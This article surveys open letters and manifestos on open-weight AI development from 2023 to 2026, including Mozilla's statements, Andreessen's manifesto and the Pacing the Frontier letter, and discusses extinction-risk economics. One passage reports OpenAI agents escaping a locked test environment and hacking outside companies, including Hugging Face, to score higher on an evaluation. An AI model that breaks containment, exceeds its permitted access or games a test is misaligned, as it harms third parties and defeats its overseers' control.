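# Open letters and manifestos for open AI development and innovation

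## The warnings these statements answered

Since 2023, technology companies, investors, researchers and programmers have published a series of open letters, manifestos and essays in favour of open and fast AI development. Most respond to warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and give priority instead to models that anyone can download, competition between developers, and faster work on technologies that protect people. The best known are a joint statement that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, organised in October 2023; the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; essays on "defensive acceleration" by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a July 2026 letter from Microsoft and other companies. Some of the writers deny the danger, some take the risk of human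 extinction seriously, and some want binding rules for AI companies.

Much of the dispute concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only as a service.

### Four statements about risk

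The exchange began in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols that made AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers objected to the race to ever larger models that nobody could understand or predict, not to AI development in general. They also asked for lasting oversight, including a dedicated regulator, liability for harm, and official tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing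 power. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures, but no industry-wide pause followed.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy. Its signers declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The center pointed out that no leaders from Meta had signed. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model seven weeks later. A signature is evidence that the signer takes the risk seriously but of little else, since someone could sign the statement and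 still favour publishing weights.

The next large statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, demanded far more. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signers from well outside computer science, including the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and evangelical leaders. The number of signers later passed 134,000.

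The institute released a US poll alongside the statement, in which 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because a person can oppose unregulated development without having a view about superintelligence. The 64% figure is a better measure of public opinion on the proposal itself.

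*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was signed entirely by employees of frontier AI developers, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. They wrote that their employers may be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of building their successors. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the signers argued that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one.

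A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the kind of failure they feared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society adapts.

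Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that the statement had 1,324 signers by early August. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One campaigner told Nolan that the list showed a strong consensus across bitter rivals. The breakdown by employer weakens that claim a little, because about three quarters of the early signers worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, which both sell closed models. In a copy of the list from the day of publication, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, 533 of the 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

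Microsoft's letter on open weights is dated 24 July 2026, four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, so it cannot be a reply to that statement. Willison reads Microsoft's letter as an attempt to keep the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models. OpenAI later signed it as a company, while hundreds of OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

None of the four groups of signers asked for limits on publishing weights. The pause letter came closest, with a call for watermarking systems to help "track model leaks". Supporters of open models still had reason to worry, because the remedies under discussion assumed that the developer keeps control of the model. For example, a verifiable pause is easier to arrange among a few companies than among everyone who has downloaded a model.

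### What an outsider can do with a model

Developers can release a model in several ways, and each step towards openness gives outsiders more to work with and leaves the developer with less control.

| Release | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| None; internal use only | Nothing | Everything |
| A service, through a chat window or an API (a channel for requests from other software) | Send requests and read the answers; sometimes adjust the model within set limits | Filters, monitoring, price, updates and withdrawal |
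| Weights alone | Run the model privately, examine its internals, retrain it for new purposes, strip out its safeguards | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce on a private copy |
| Weights with code and training data, or enough information about the data | All of the above, and also study how training produced the model and, with enough computing power, rebuild it | Very little |

People often call the third kind "open source", but in its stricter sense the term covers only the fourth. Researchers who have only the weights can test what a model does and study how it works, but they cannot check what went into it. Even when a large model is free to download, not everyone can run it, because the biggest ones need expensive specialised hardware.

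The parties disagree most about the difference between offering a model as a service and releasing it for download. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described two layers of protection for GPT-4. In the first, OpenAI used people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests. In the second, which lay outside the model, automated detection and human reviewers watched for misuse so that the company could warn users or take action against them. A person who downloads a model gets only the first layer. That layer is weak protection against someone determined, because the refusal behavior is stored in the weights, and fine-tuning (further training that changes how an existing model behaves) can remove it.

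OpenAI had another reason besides safety for keeping its model weights private. Altman told the senators that the company offered its most powerful models as services partly to protect its intellectual property, and that it shared the weights only with Microsoft.

A service can also become unavailable. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 customers lost all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. No company or government could have cut off access to a model already stored on thousands of private machines. Whether that is a defect of open weights or their main advantage depends on which danger a person fears most.

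### Misuse, loss of control and concentration of power

Misuse means people using AI to do harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. This risk is the most direct argument against open weights, because the publisher cannot monitor users, cut off an abuser, or recall the model if it proves more dangerous than the tests suggested. Defenders of open models answer that attackers have other tools and that the people who guard against attacks need good models too. Both replies are empirical claims that could be true of one model but not of a more capable one.

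Loss of control is a different worry, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions without anyone wanting the result. It is less clear whether openness raises or lowers this risk. Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers look for faults that the developer has missed or not disclosed. It also increases the number of parties who would have to agree to any slowdown, and a single careless one might be enough to cause a loss of control. Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee control either. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were a newly released closed model and, Nolan writes, a more capable research system that the company had never released.

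The third danger, concentration of power, is that a few companies or governments come to control a technology that everyone else depends on. The argument for openness is strongest here, since no single firm can withdraw, reprice or quietly change a published model. In a July 2026 passage that Willison quotes, Microsoft and its co-signers wrote that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves "critical technology in the hands of a few providers". People on the risk side share the fear. The pause letter said that decisions about replacing human work and building nonhuman minds "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Its signers wanted regulators to take charge of those decisions, whereas open-model advocates would rather spread the technology itself. Amodei worries about a different concentration, in which authoritarian governments build models more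 powerful than American ones. On that view, publishing weights may make matters worse, because rival states can download them too.

The inability to recall a published model therefore counts as a disadvantage under the first heading and a benefit under the third. Much of the disagreement between the documents comes from different rankings of the three.

### What governments were considering in autumn 2023

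The first three open-development statements appeared between mid-October and the end of November 2023, when AI rules seemed imminent in several places.

Licensing had been under discussion since the spring. Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). His written testimony urged the government to consider licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a similar plan, which the AGORA archive of policy texts holds as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes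 for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit them, and people harmed by a model could sue.

The senators did not mention open weights, but parts of their plan would have been hard to apply to them. A company can report incidents on its own service, but it will not hear about most of what happens on other people's computers. The senators also wanted export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China and Russia, and it is hard to see how a developer could comply while posting the same models on the internet. They did not say who would be responsible for harm done with a copy that someone else had modified. The framework was an outline rather than a bill, so these problems may have had solutions, but a developer that published its weights would still have had more to fear from it than OpenAI did.

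President Biden's executive order of 30 October went less far, but it was the first of these measures to address published weights explicitly. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to disclose their training plans, the results of safety tests, who held the weights and how the weights were protected, but the reporting rules did not forbid publication.

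President Biden's executive order left the question of open weights to an inquiry. It acknowledged that wide availability could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the removal of safeguards as its example of a risk. The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy, which could be voluntary, regulatory or international. Supporters of open weights could use the consultation to make their case, but the government might still decide to restrict publication. The agency responsible, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

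Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They set no binding rules, but planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop policies suited to each country. They also acknowledged that regulation should be proportionate and friendly to innovation. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute at the summit, a public body for testing models, and UK Parliament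 records mention a scientific report led by Bengio.

The governments at Bletchley named intentional misuse and problems of control as two sources of danger from frontier AI. They did not list the concentration of power in a few companies. Mozilla published its joint statement the day before the summit opened.

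## The 2023 joint statement on AI safety and openness

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October 2023, is about 350 words long. The archived page shows 1,821 signatures. The signers called for "openness, transparency, and broad access" in AI to be "a global priority", a phrase the Center for AI Safety had used five months earlier about the risk of extinction. The statement does not mention extinction. It refers to "current and future harms" and "society-scale harm", wording that suits readers who worry about discrimination as well as those who worry about catastrophe.

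### The argument

The signers conceded early on that open models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They answered that the same is true of proprietary technologies. It is, but this doesn't tell a policymaker much, since one kind of model could still be far more open to abuse than the other. The signers didn't estimate how much it matters that a publisher of weights cannot cut off an abuser. A week later, Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a blog post co-written by Mozilla Foundation president Mark Surman, went further and claimed that proprietary technologies "are just as likely to be abused". The post appealed to "internet history" for this and gave no figures.

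The signers next claimed that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They said they had seen this "time and time again" but named no case. The idea comes from open-source software, where outsiders can read the code, find a flaw and propose a fix. Surman's blog post gives one example from AI, in which open-source work exposed critical bugs in tools that AI developers use. Those bugs were in ordinary software that surrounds a model, so the example does not show that outsiders can find and fix faults in the model itself, whose weights nobody can read line by line.

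In the statement's sharpest sentence, the signers called the idea that "tight and proprietary control" of the most important models is the only path to safety "naive at best, dangerous at worst". That idea is extreme, and many people worried about AI risk could reject it too. Altman's licensing proposal, for example, covered only models above a threshold of capability. Someone who wanted to keep only the few most capable models closed and publish the rest could have signed the statement without contradiction.

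Finally, the signers warned that "quickly rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation. They did not say which kind was wrong or how it would do this harm. The usual explanation is that compliance costs burden small developers more than large ones. A volunteer project may stop because of a licence cost that a company with a legal department can absorb.

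Having made this case, they asked for investment in "a spectrum of approaches" from open source to open science. The money was to serve three aims:

- independent research, collaboration and shared knowledge, so that people understand the capabilities, risks and harms of AI sooner
- public scrutiny and accountability, with help for regulators to adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems
- lower barriers to entry for newcomers who want to build responsible AI

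They did not say who should pay, or how much.

The statement has larger gaps. The signers did not say how capable a model would have to be before its developer should keep the weights private, and they proposed no test for a model to pass before release. They named no law or bill, although President Biden had signed his executive order the day before and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed a licensing plan. They acknowledged the debate over what "open" means in AI but declined to settle it, so the statement applies equally to releases of weights alone and to full open-source releases with code and data. It also does not make clear whether the signers would have published a model that gave real help to someone making a biological weapon.

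The signers probably had to leave these gaps in order to agree. They wrote that they held "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", and claimed to agree strongly on only one thing, that "open, responsible and transparent approaches" would be critical to safety. Each signer could interpret "responsible" differently.

### Who signed

The first 82 signatories listed come from groups that seldom agree about technology policy. Amba Kak signed from AI Now, a research institute that criticises the power of large technology companies, and Joy Buolamwini from the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta also signed, along with three people from the French start-up Mistral and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. Two serving ministers signed, Jean-Noël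 Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan, as did Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Jimmy Wales of the Wikimedia Foundation. Eight of the 82 had a Mozilla affiliation, and none gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft as an employer.

This range of signatories makes it hard to dismiss the statement as lobbying by companies that publish weights, even though several such companies took part. But Buolamwini and Midha can both want openness and want opposite things from a regulator, so the 1,821 signatures are good evidence of broad support for openness in general, but not of support for any particular rule.

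At least two signers of Mozilla's statement, Tang and the security researcher Bruce Schneier, had already signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of extinction. But in his post *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* of 1 June 2023, Schneier explained that he did not think AI threatened human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, risks "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had overlooked the word "extinction". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements, though he signed Mozilla's five months later.

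Other signers of Mozilla's statement had openly disputed the warnings. In an essay quoted in Schneier's post, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and two co-authors argued that more urgent harms from existing AI deserved more weight than runaway AI. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI laboratory, told a reporter that he had "a hard time seeing how humanity could go extinct".

Ressa and Tang went the other way, supporting the AI Red Lines call in September 2025 for governments to agree on and enforce bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. In a comment for the campaign, Ressa warned that without safeguards the world might soon face "epistemic chaos, engineered pandemics, and systematic human rights violation". Their support does not conflict with Mozilla's statement, because a government can ban particular uses of AI and still let developers publish most models.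 The two camps therefore overlap a little, but two or three names out of 1,821 are too few to show how common it was to support both.

### Mozilla's case for binding rules

Mozilla itself wanted regulation. *A Third Way on AI*, by Surman and his co-author, proposed three levers: well-designed regulation, open markets and open source. They complained that the public debate offered a choice between "unbridled optimism, or existential fear". Regulation would protect people from harm and hold companies accountable when they caused it. To open markets, they wanted governments to enforce competition law and adopt rules that restrain dominant firms before they do damage, as a British bill then proposed. They pointed out that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already invested in the leading AI start-ups.

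Mozilla also took a position on the previous week's events. The two writers welcomed Biden's order, including the consultation on open weights, but disliked the Bletchley summit's emphasis on self-regulation by AI companies, which they said "isn't really governance at all". They also disliked talk of licensing large language models, and accused some people of using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. They did not treat open source as a cure-all, and warned that companies could twist it to consolidate their power.

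The next day, Surman (2023) put the case to the US Senate in *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to a series of meetings for senators. He began his argument with "Regulation is necessary". He opposed a restrictive licensing regime because it would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers. But he also opposed exempting small companies or open-source developers from oversight, or their products from binding rules. He said all projects, "open source or not", could have to meet minimum criteria for responsible release, and he distinguished this requirement from a ban on open models because of hypothetical harms.

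That is a release test of the kind missing from the joint statement, but only in principle, because Surman did not specify the criteria. Developers could easily meet a requirement to publish documentation and test results. But if they had to prove that nobody could remove a model's safeguards, probably no open-weight model would pass, and the rule would become the ban that Surman opposed.

He was more specific about liability, giving the example of a company that adapts a large laboratory's model into a chatbot for people with mental health problems, and the chatbot gives them harmful advice. The company might be at fault, or the laboratory might be, because some flaws, such as bias and a tendency to invent facts, enter during the original training. Surman therefore told the senators to be sceptical of proposals to regulate only the final application, and wanted responsibility shared along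 the whole chain from training data to product. Open-source developers would carry some of it in proportion to their means, so a small nonprofit would not face the same demands as a large technology company that publishes models as part of its business strategy.

This last distinction could apply to Meta, two of whose researchers had signed the joint statement. Surman warned the senators that many actors were using "narratives of openness as a facade" for their own interests, and that not everything labeled "open" deserves the label. He also asked for a federal privacy law. Mozilla's later campaign page, *Sign the Petition*, takes the same position, combining open-source collaboration with "safeguards to prevent misuse" and enforceable regulation.

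### Three other letters of 2023

LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets for training AI, defended open models six months before Mozilla did. It released *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* and a summary, *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), on 28 April, while the Parliament was working on the EU's AI Act. Its supporters included a European network of AI research institutes, an association of more than 400 German AI companies, and two people who later signed Mozilla's statement, Irina Rish and Jenia Jitsev.

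LAION was writing about a particular bill, so it could make specific requests. It feared that the draft would treat every foundation model (a general model that others adapt for many purposes) as high-risk. It asked the Parliament to set requirements in proportion to a model's actual risk and, "where appropriate", to exempt open-source models from rules meant for closed services. It used "open source" to mean releasing the data, the training code and the weights. It also wanted public supercomputing centres, so that European researchers would not depend on a few foreign companies. The highest-risk systems would undergo tests there in a closed environment with strong security controls. LAION thus accepted that some systems need containment, at least during testing, a point that Mozilla's signers did not raise. It was less cautious in a second letter that September, *Towards a Transparent AI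 Future* (2023), which credited open-source AI with "security unmatched by closed systems".

The British Computer Society, a professional body with about 70,000 members, now calls itself BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT. Its letter, *The future of AI*, addresses a different question from LAION's and does not mention open models. It opens by stating that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". By 14 July 2023 it had 1,374 signers, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The signers also asked for professional and technical standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation".

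BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, suggested that "licensed and ethical professionals" should create and manage AI. This would license the individuals who build AI, whereas Altman and the senators had proposed licensing models or their developers. It would also suit BCS, whose business is professional standards. The signers disagreed with the Center for AI Safety about the danger but wanted more regulation than many people who shared its fears about extinction. BCS's own policy was that governments should regulate the use of AI and not the technology itself. Surman told the Senate to distrust that approach.

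Andreessen Horowitz organised the third letter, which went to President Biden in early November, days after the executive order. According to Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, the signers included Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of the online shopping company Shopify. Lütke had just written that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Mensch and LeCun signed both this letter and Mozilla's. McNamara (2023), an engineer who explained in *Open Source AI* why he signed, objected to the order's "broad definitions", which he feared would slow open-source work and leave AI to large companies. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told Press Herald that making companies report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. However, the order's initial thresholds were so high that few start-ups would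 have had to report.

The letter to Biden also contained a serious technical error. Its signers claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how an AI model reaches its conclusions. If that had been true, outsiders could have inspected a published model and found its dangers. Two signers, Casado and the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that the claim was false.

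Other defenders of open models received the same order more warmly. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, called it "good news on paper" but cautioned that its effect would depend on the details. Mozilla's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's partners differed even more before the Senate. A month after Surman told the senators that regulation was necessary, Casado (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, began his submission with "The Threat of AI Doomerism". He argued that unsupported predictions of disaster were likely to produce misguided laws.

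### The letter of March 2024

Mozilla's next joint letter filled some of the gaps in the first. Shortly before the Commerce Department's consultation on open weights closed, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, organised a response addressed to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), dated 25 March, has 23 organisations and 24 academics as signatories. They include groups on the left and advocates of free markets, but no major AI company. Pineau, Schneier and Narayanan signed again, Pineau this time under McGill University. Dawn Song of Berkeley, who had signed the extinction statement, joined them.

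The signatories were more careful than Mozilla's had been in 2023. "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial", they wrote, and they accepted that it may make some risks worse. They said the government should assess marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and other existing tools. Someone who fears that open models will produce disinformation, for instance, should first ask how easily a propagandist could get the same result from a closed image generator or Photoshop. The signatories also asked for better indicators of danger than the amount of computing power used in training, which was the main trigger in Biden's order.

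The signatories argued hardest against broad export controls on weights, which officials were then discussing. They said such controls could hold back American companies and hamper safety testing that depends on open models, and might not work. They also thought courts might find the controls unconstitutional, as some judges had found limits on publishing encryption software. This legal argument is uncertain, partly because the court withdrew one of the two rulings they cited, as they acknowledged in a footnote. Both rulings also concerned source code, which programmers write and read, whereas weights are produced by training and are unintelligible to people.

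Mozilla (2024) announced the letter in blunter terms than the signatories used. It accused leading AI companies of hiding "a clear agenda to stifle competition" behind their warnings about misuse. It also summarised one of the letter's points as a call to focus on AI applications rather than models, which is hard to reconcile with what Surman had told the Senate four months earlier. The letter recommends enforcing existing law against particular harms, such as violations of civil rights, and avoiding broad restrictions on general-purpose software. A coalition of 47 may have needed to compromise on this point, but Mozilla's announcement does not make clear whether Mozilla still wanted duties on model developers.

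The signatories asked for "clear evidence of marginal risks" before any restriction, which put the burden of proof on people who wanted limits. This is reasonable for most products, but nobody can recall published weights, so the evidence might arrive too late to act on. Testing before release, or experience with closed models of similar ability, could supply some evidence in time. The signatories urged the government to work with the open-source community on "better standards for testing and releasing open models", but did not say what should happen to a model that failed the tests.

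## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the cost of delay

Mozilla's coalition asked governments not to restrict open models without evidence of harm. Marc Andreessen objected to slowing AI for any reason, because he thought delay itself kills people. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so the rules he opposes could cost him money. This financial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

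Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, set out his creed on 16 October, two weeks before Mozilla's first statement. Much of it consists of short declarations beginning "We believe", and most of them concern markets, energy and population rather than AI. In place of references he gave a list of "patron saints" to read. His case against slowing AI has four premises and a conclusion:

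1. Everything good depends on economic growth, and societies that stop growing decline.
2. Growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking and resources have limits, so only technology can sustain growth for ever.
3. Free markets direct technology better than planners can, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers.
4. AI is a "universal problem solver" that could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics.
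5. Therefore any slowing of AI will cost lives. Andreessen calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

The conclusion does not follow, even if all four premises are true. They show at most that AI will save some lives, whereas the conclusion covers every slowdown, however short and whatever it achieves. Drug trials delay useful medicines, and people die as a result, but the trials also keep harmful medicines off the market. Andreessen needs a further premise, that slowing AI would never prevent more deaths than it caused.

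Andreessen comes closest to addressing human extinction when he claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology created. He cites the Green Revolution as the answer to starvation, and vaccines as the answer to pandemics. These examples are poor evidence about extinction because in each case enough people survived the problem to invent the solution.

Noah Smith, an economics writer who had endorsed the manifesto, objected to the third premise. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published on Noahpinion, he listed inventions that owed much to government, including nuclear power, the internet and the Covid vaccines. He added that monopolies had done some of the most important research, because they could afford work that mostly benefited others. The transistor came from Bell Labs and much of generative AI from Google. Smith's optimism depends on good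 policy. He thinks new technology usually improves life, but factory work became tolerable and air travel safe only after years of regulation.

### The 2% figure

Andreessen also called innovation "inherently philanthropic", citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), NBER's summary of Nordhaus's paper, reports that innovators in American non-farm businesses captured about 2.2% of the gains in the decades after the Second World War. They kept about 7% in the first year, and the extra profit then shrank by 20% a year as rivals copied or overtook them. The 2.2% is an average, and drug companies with strong patents may keep far more, so it is weak evidence about what AI companies will keep.

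A bigger problem is that the calculation includes only lower prices for buyers and extra profits for sellers, and leaves out harm to anyone else. If a company invents a cheaper dye but poisons a river making it, the calculation includes the gains to the company and its customers but not the losses to people who fished downstream. The 2% figure therefore describes how innovators and customers divide the gains, not whether the gains exceed the harm. Nordhaus won a Nobel prize for work on climate change, the standard example of harm that market prices leave out.

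Smith argued that the same imbalance justifies public funding. If most of the benefit goes to other people, inventors have too little reason to invent, so markets alone will produce less innovation than society wants.

### Enemies and precaution

In a section of the manifesto headed "The Enemy", Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that a "mass demoralization campaign" has spread them for sixty years. The names he gives for this campaign include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "sustainability". He also lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to their own advantage, and Mozilla's signers would have agreed with him about those.

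The manifesto's list of enemies includes both the fear of human extinction and the routine work of removing fraud from a website, and Andreessen doesn't argue against them individually. Smith thought that some of the enemies, such as the movement to shrink the economy, belonged on the list, but that sustainability did not. He imagined a small band of people who live on fruit and learn to cook and digest the seeds. They eat better for a while, but because they eat the seeds, the trees die out. Smith's remedy was more technology, in this case deliberate planting, but the band would have to notice the problem while some trees were still alive.

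Andreessen attacks the precautionary principle at greater length. The weak form of the principle, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious harm. The strong form is that nobody may use a new technology until they have shown that it is safe. Andreessen writes that the principle would have stopped nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, a claim that is plausible only for the strong form. The 2023 pause letter came close to the strong form by demanding proof of safety, but the one-sentence statement on extinction did not.

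Marc Andreessen is right that strong versions of the precautionary principle leave out the harm of doing without a technology. His example, nuclear power, is a good one because countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal, and coal smoke kills people every year. His history of the principle is less reliable. He claims without a source that it "was invented to prevent" civilian nuclear power, but it is usually traced to West German clean-air policy in the 1970s.

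Precaution makes most sense when nobody can undo the harm. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled a technology with large benefits and uncertain dangers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises their result as showing that gradual adoption may be best for society when adopters do not bear all the harm the technology causes. Gradual adoption is a kind of deceleration, though it falls well short of a ban.

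### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen put no numbers on his claim, but simple ones show what it depends on. Suppose that delaying AI by a year costs one million lives, and that researchers use the year to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the lives lost and the lives saved balance on average when the risk falls by

1,000,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00012,

or about 0.012 percentage points. A delay that lowered the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.98% would save more lives than it cost. The threshold stays low even with assumptions that favour Andreessen.

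| Lives lost to a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| 60 million, roughly all the world's deaths in a year | 0.73 percentage points |

This arithmetic leaves out future generations, who would make extinction a much greater loss, and the poverty and illness that AI might relieve without saving a life. Most importantly, it assumes that a delay makes AI safer. If careful laboratories stopped while careless ones carried on, the risk might rise, and lives would be lost to the delay with no gain in safety. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also explains how speed itself can reduce risk, because faster progress can bring safety sooner.

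Andreessen could have used any of these points. He could also have argued that a year's work on safety would lower the risk by less than 1 in 8,200. The dispute depends on the size of that reduction, and the manifesto contains no estimate of it.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, built the probability of extinction into his analysis. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper published a month after the manifesto, first imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a fixed chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as

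δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is around $40,000. At a yearly risk of 1%, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings 10%, so it is worth having. At 2% the cost is 12%, and society should stop at once.

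As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. With γ at 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction. Jones writes that his two risk levels are "completely made up", so the useful result is how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

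In his second model, society faces a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or makes life better from then on. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for each of four possible benefits. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and infinite consumption represents a "singularity", in which growth becomes explosive.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
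|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In Jones's model, when γ is 2 or 3, consumption can improve a person's well-being only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Extra years of life have no such limit, so preventing deaths can justify risks that wealth alone does not. This supports Andreessen, who stressed the deaths that AI could prevent.

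However, the table compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, while Andreessen opposed even a short delay. Jones did not calculate the risk reduction that would justify a short delay, but it follows from his equations. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI also halves mortality, the threshold rises to about 0.6 points. Someone could therefore accept a 29% chance of extinction rather than never have AI, and still prefer to wait a year for a modest reduction in that risk.

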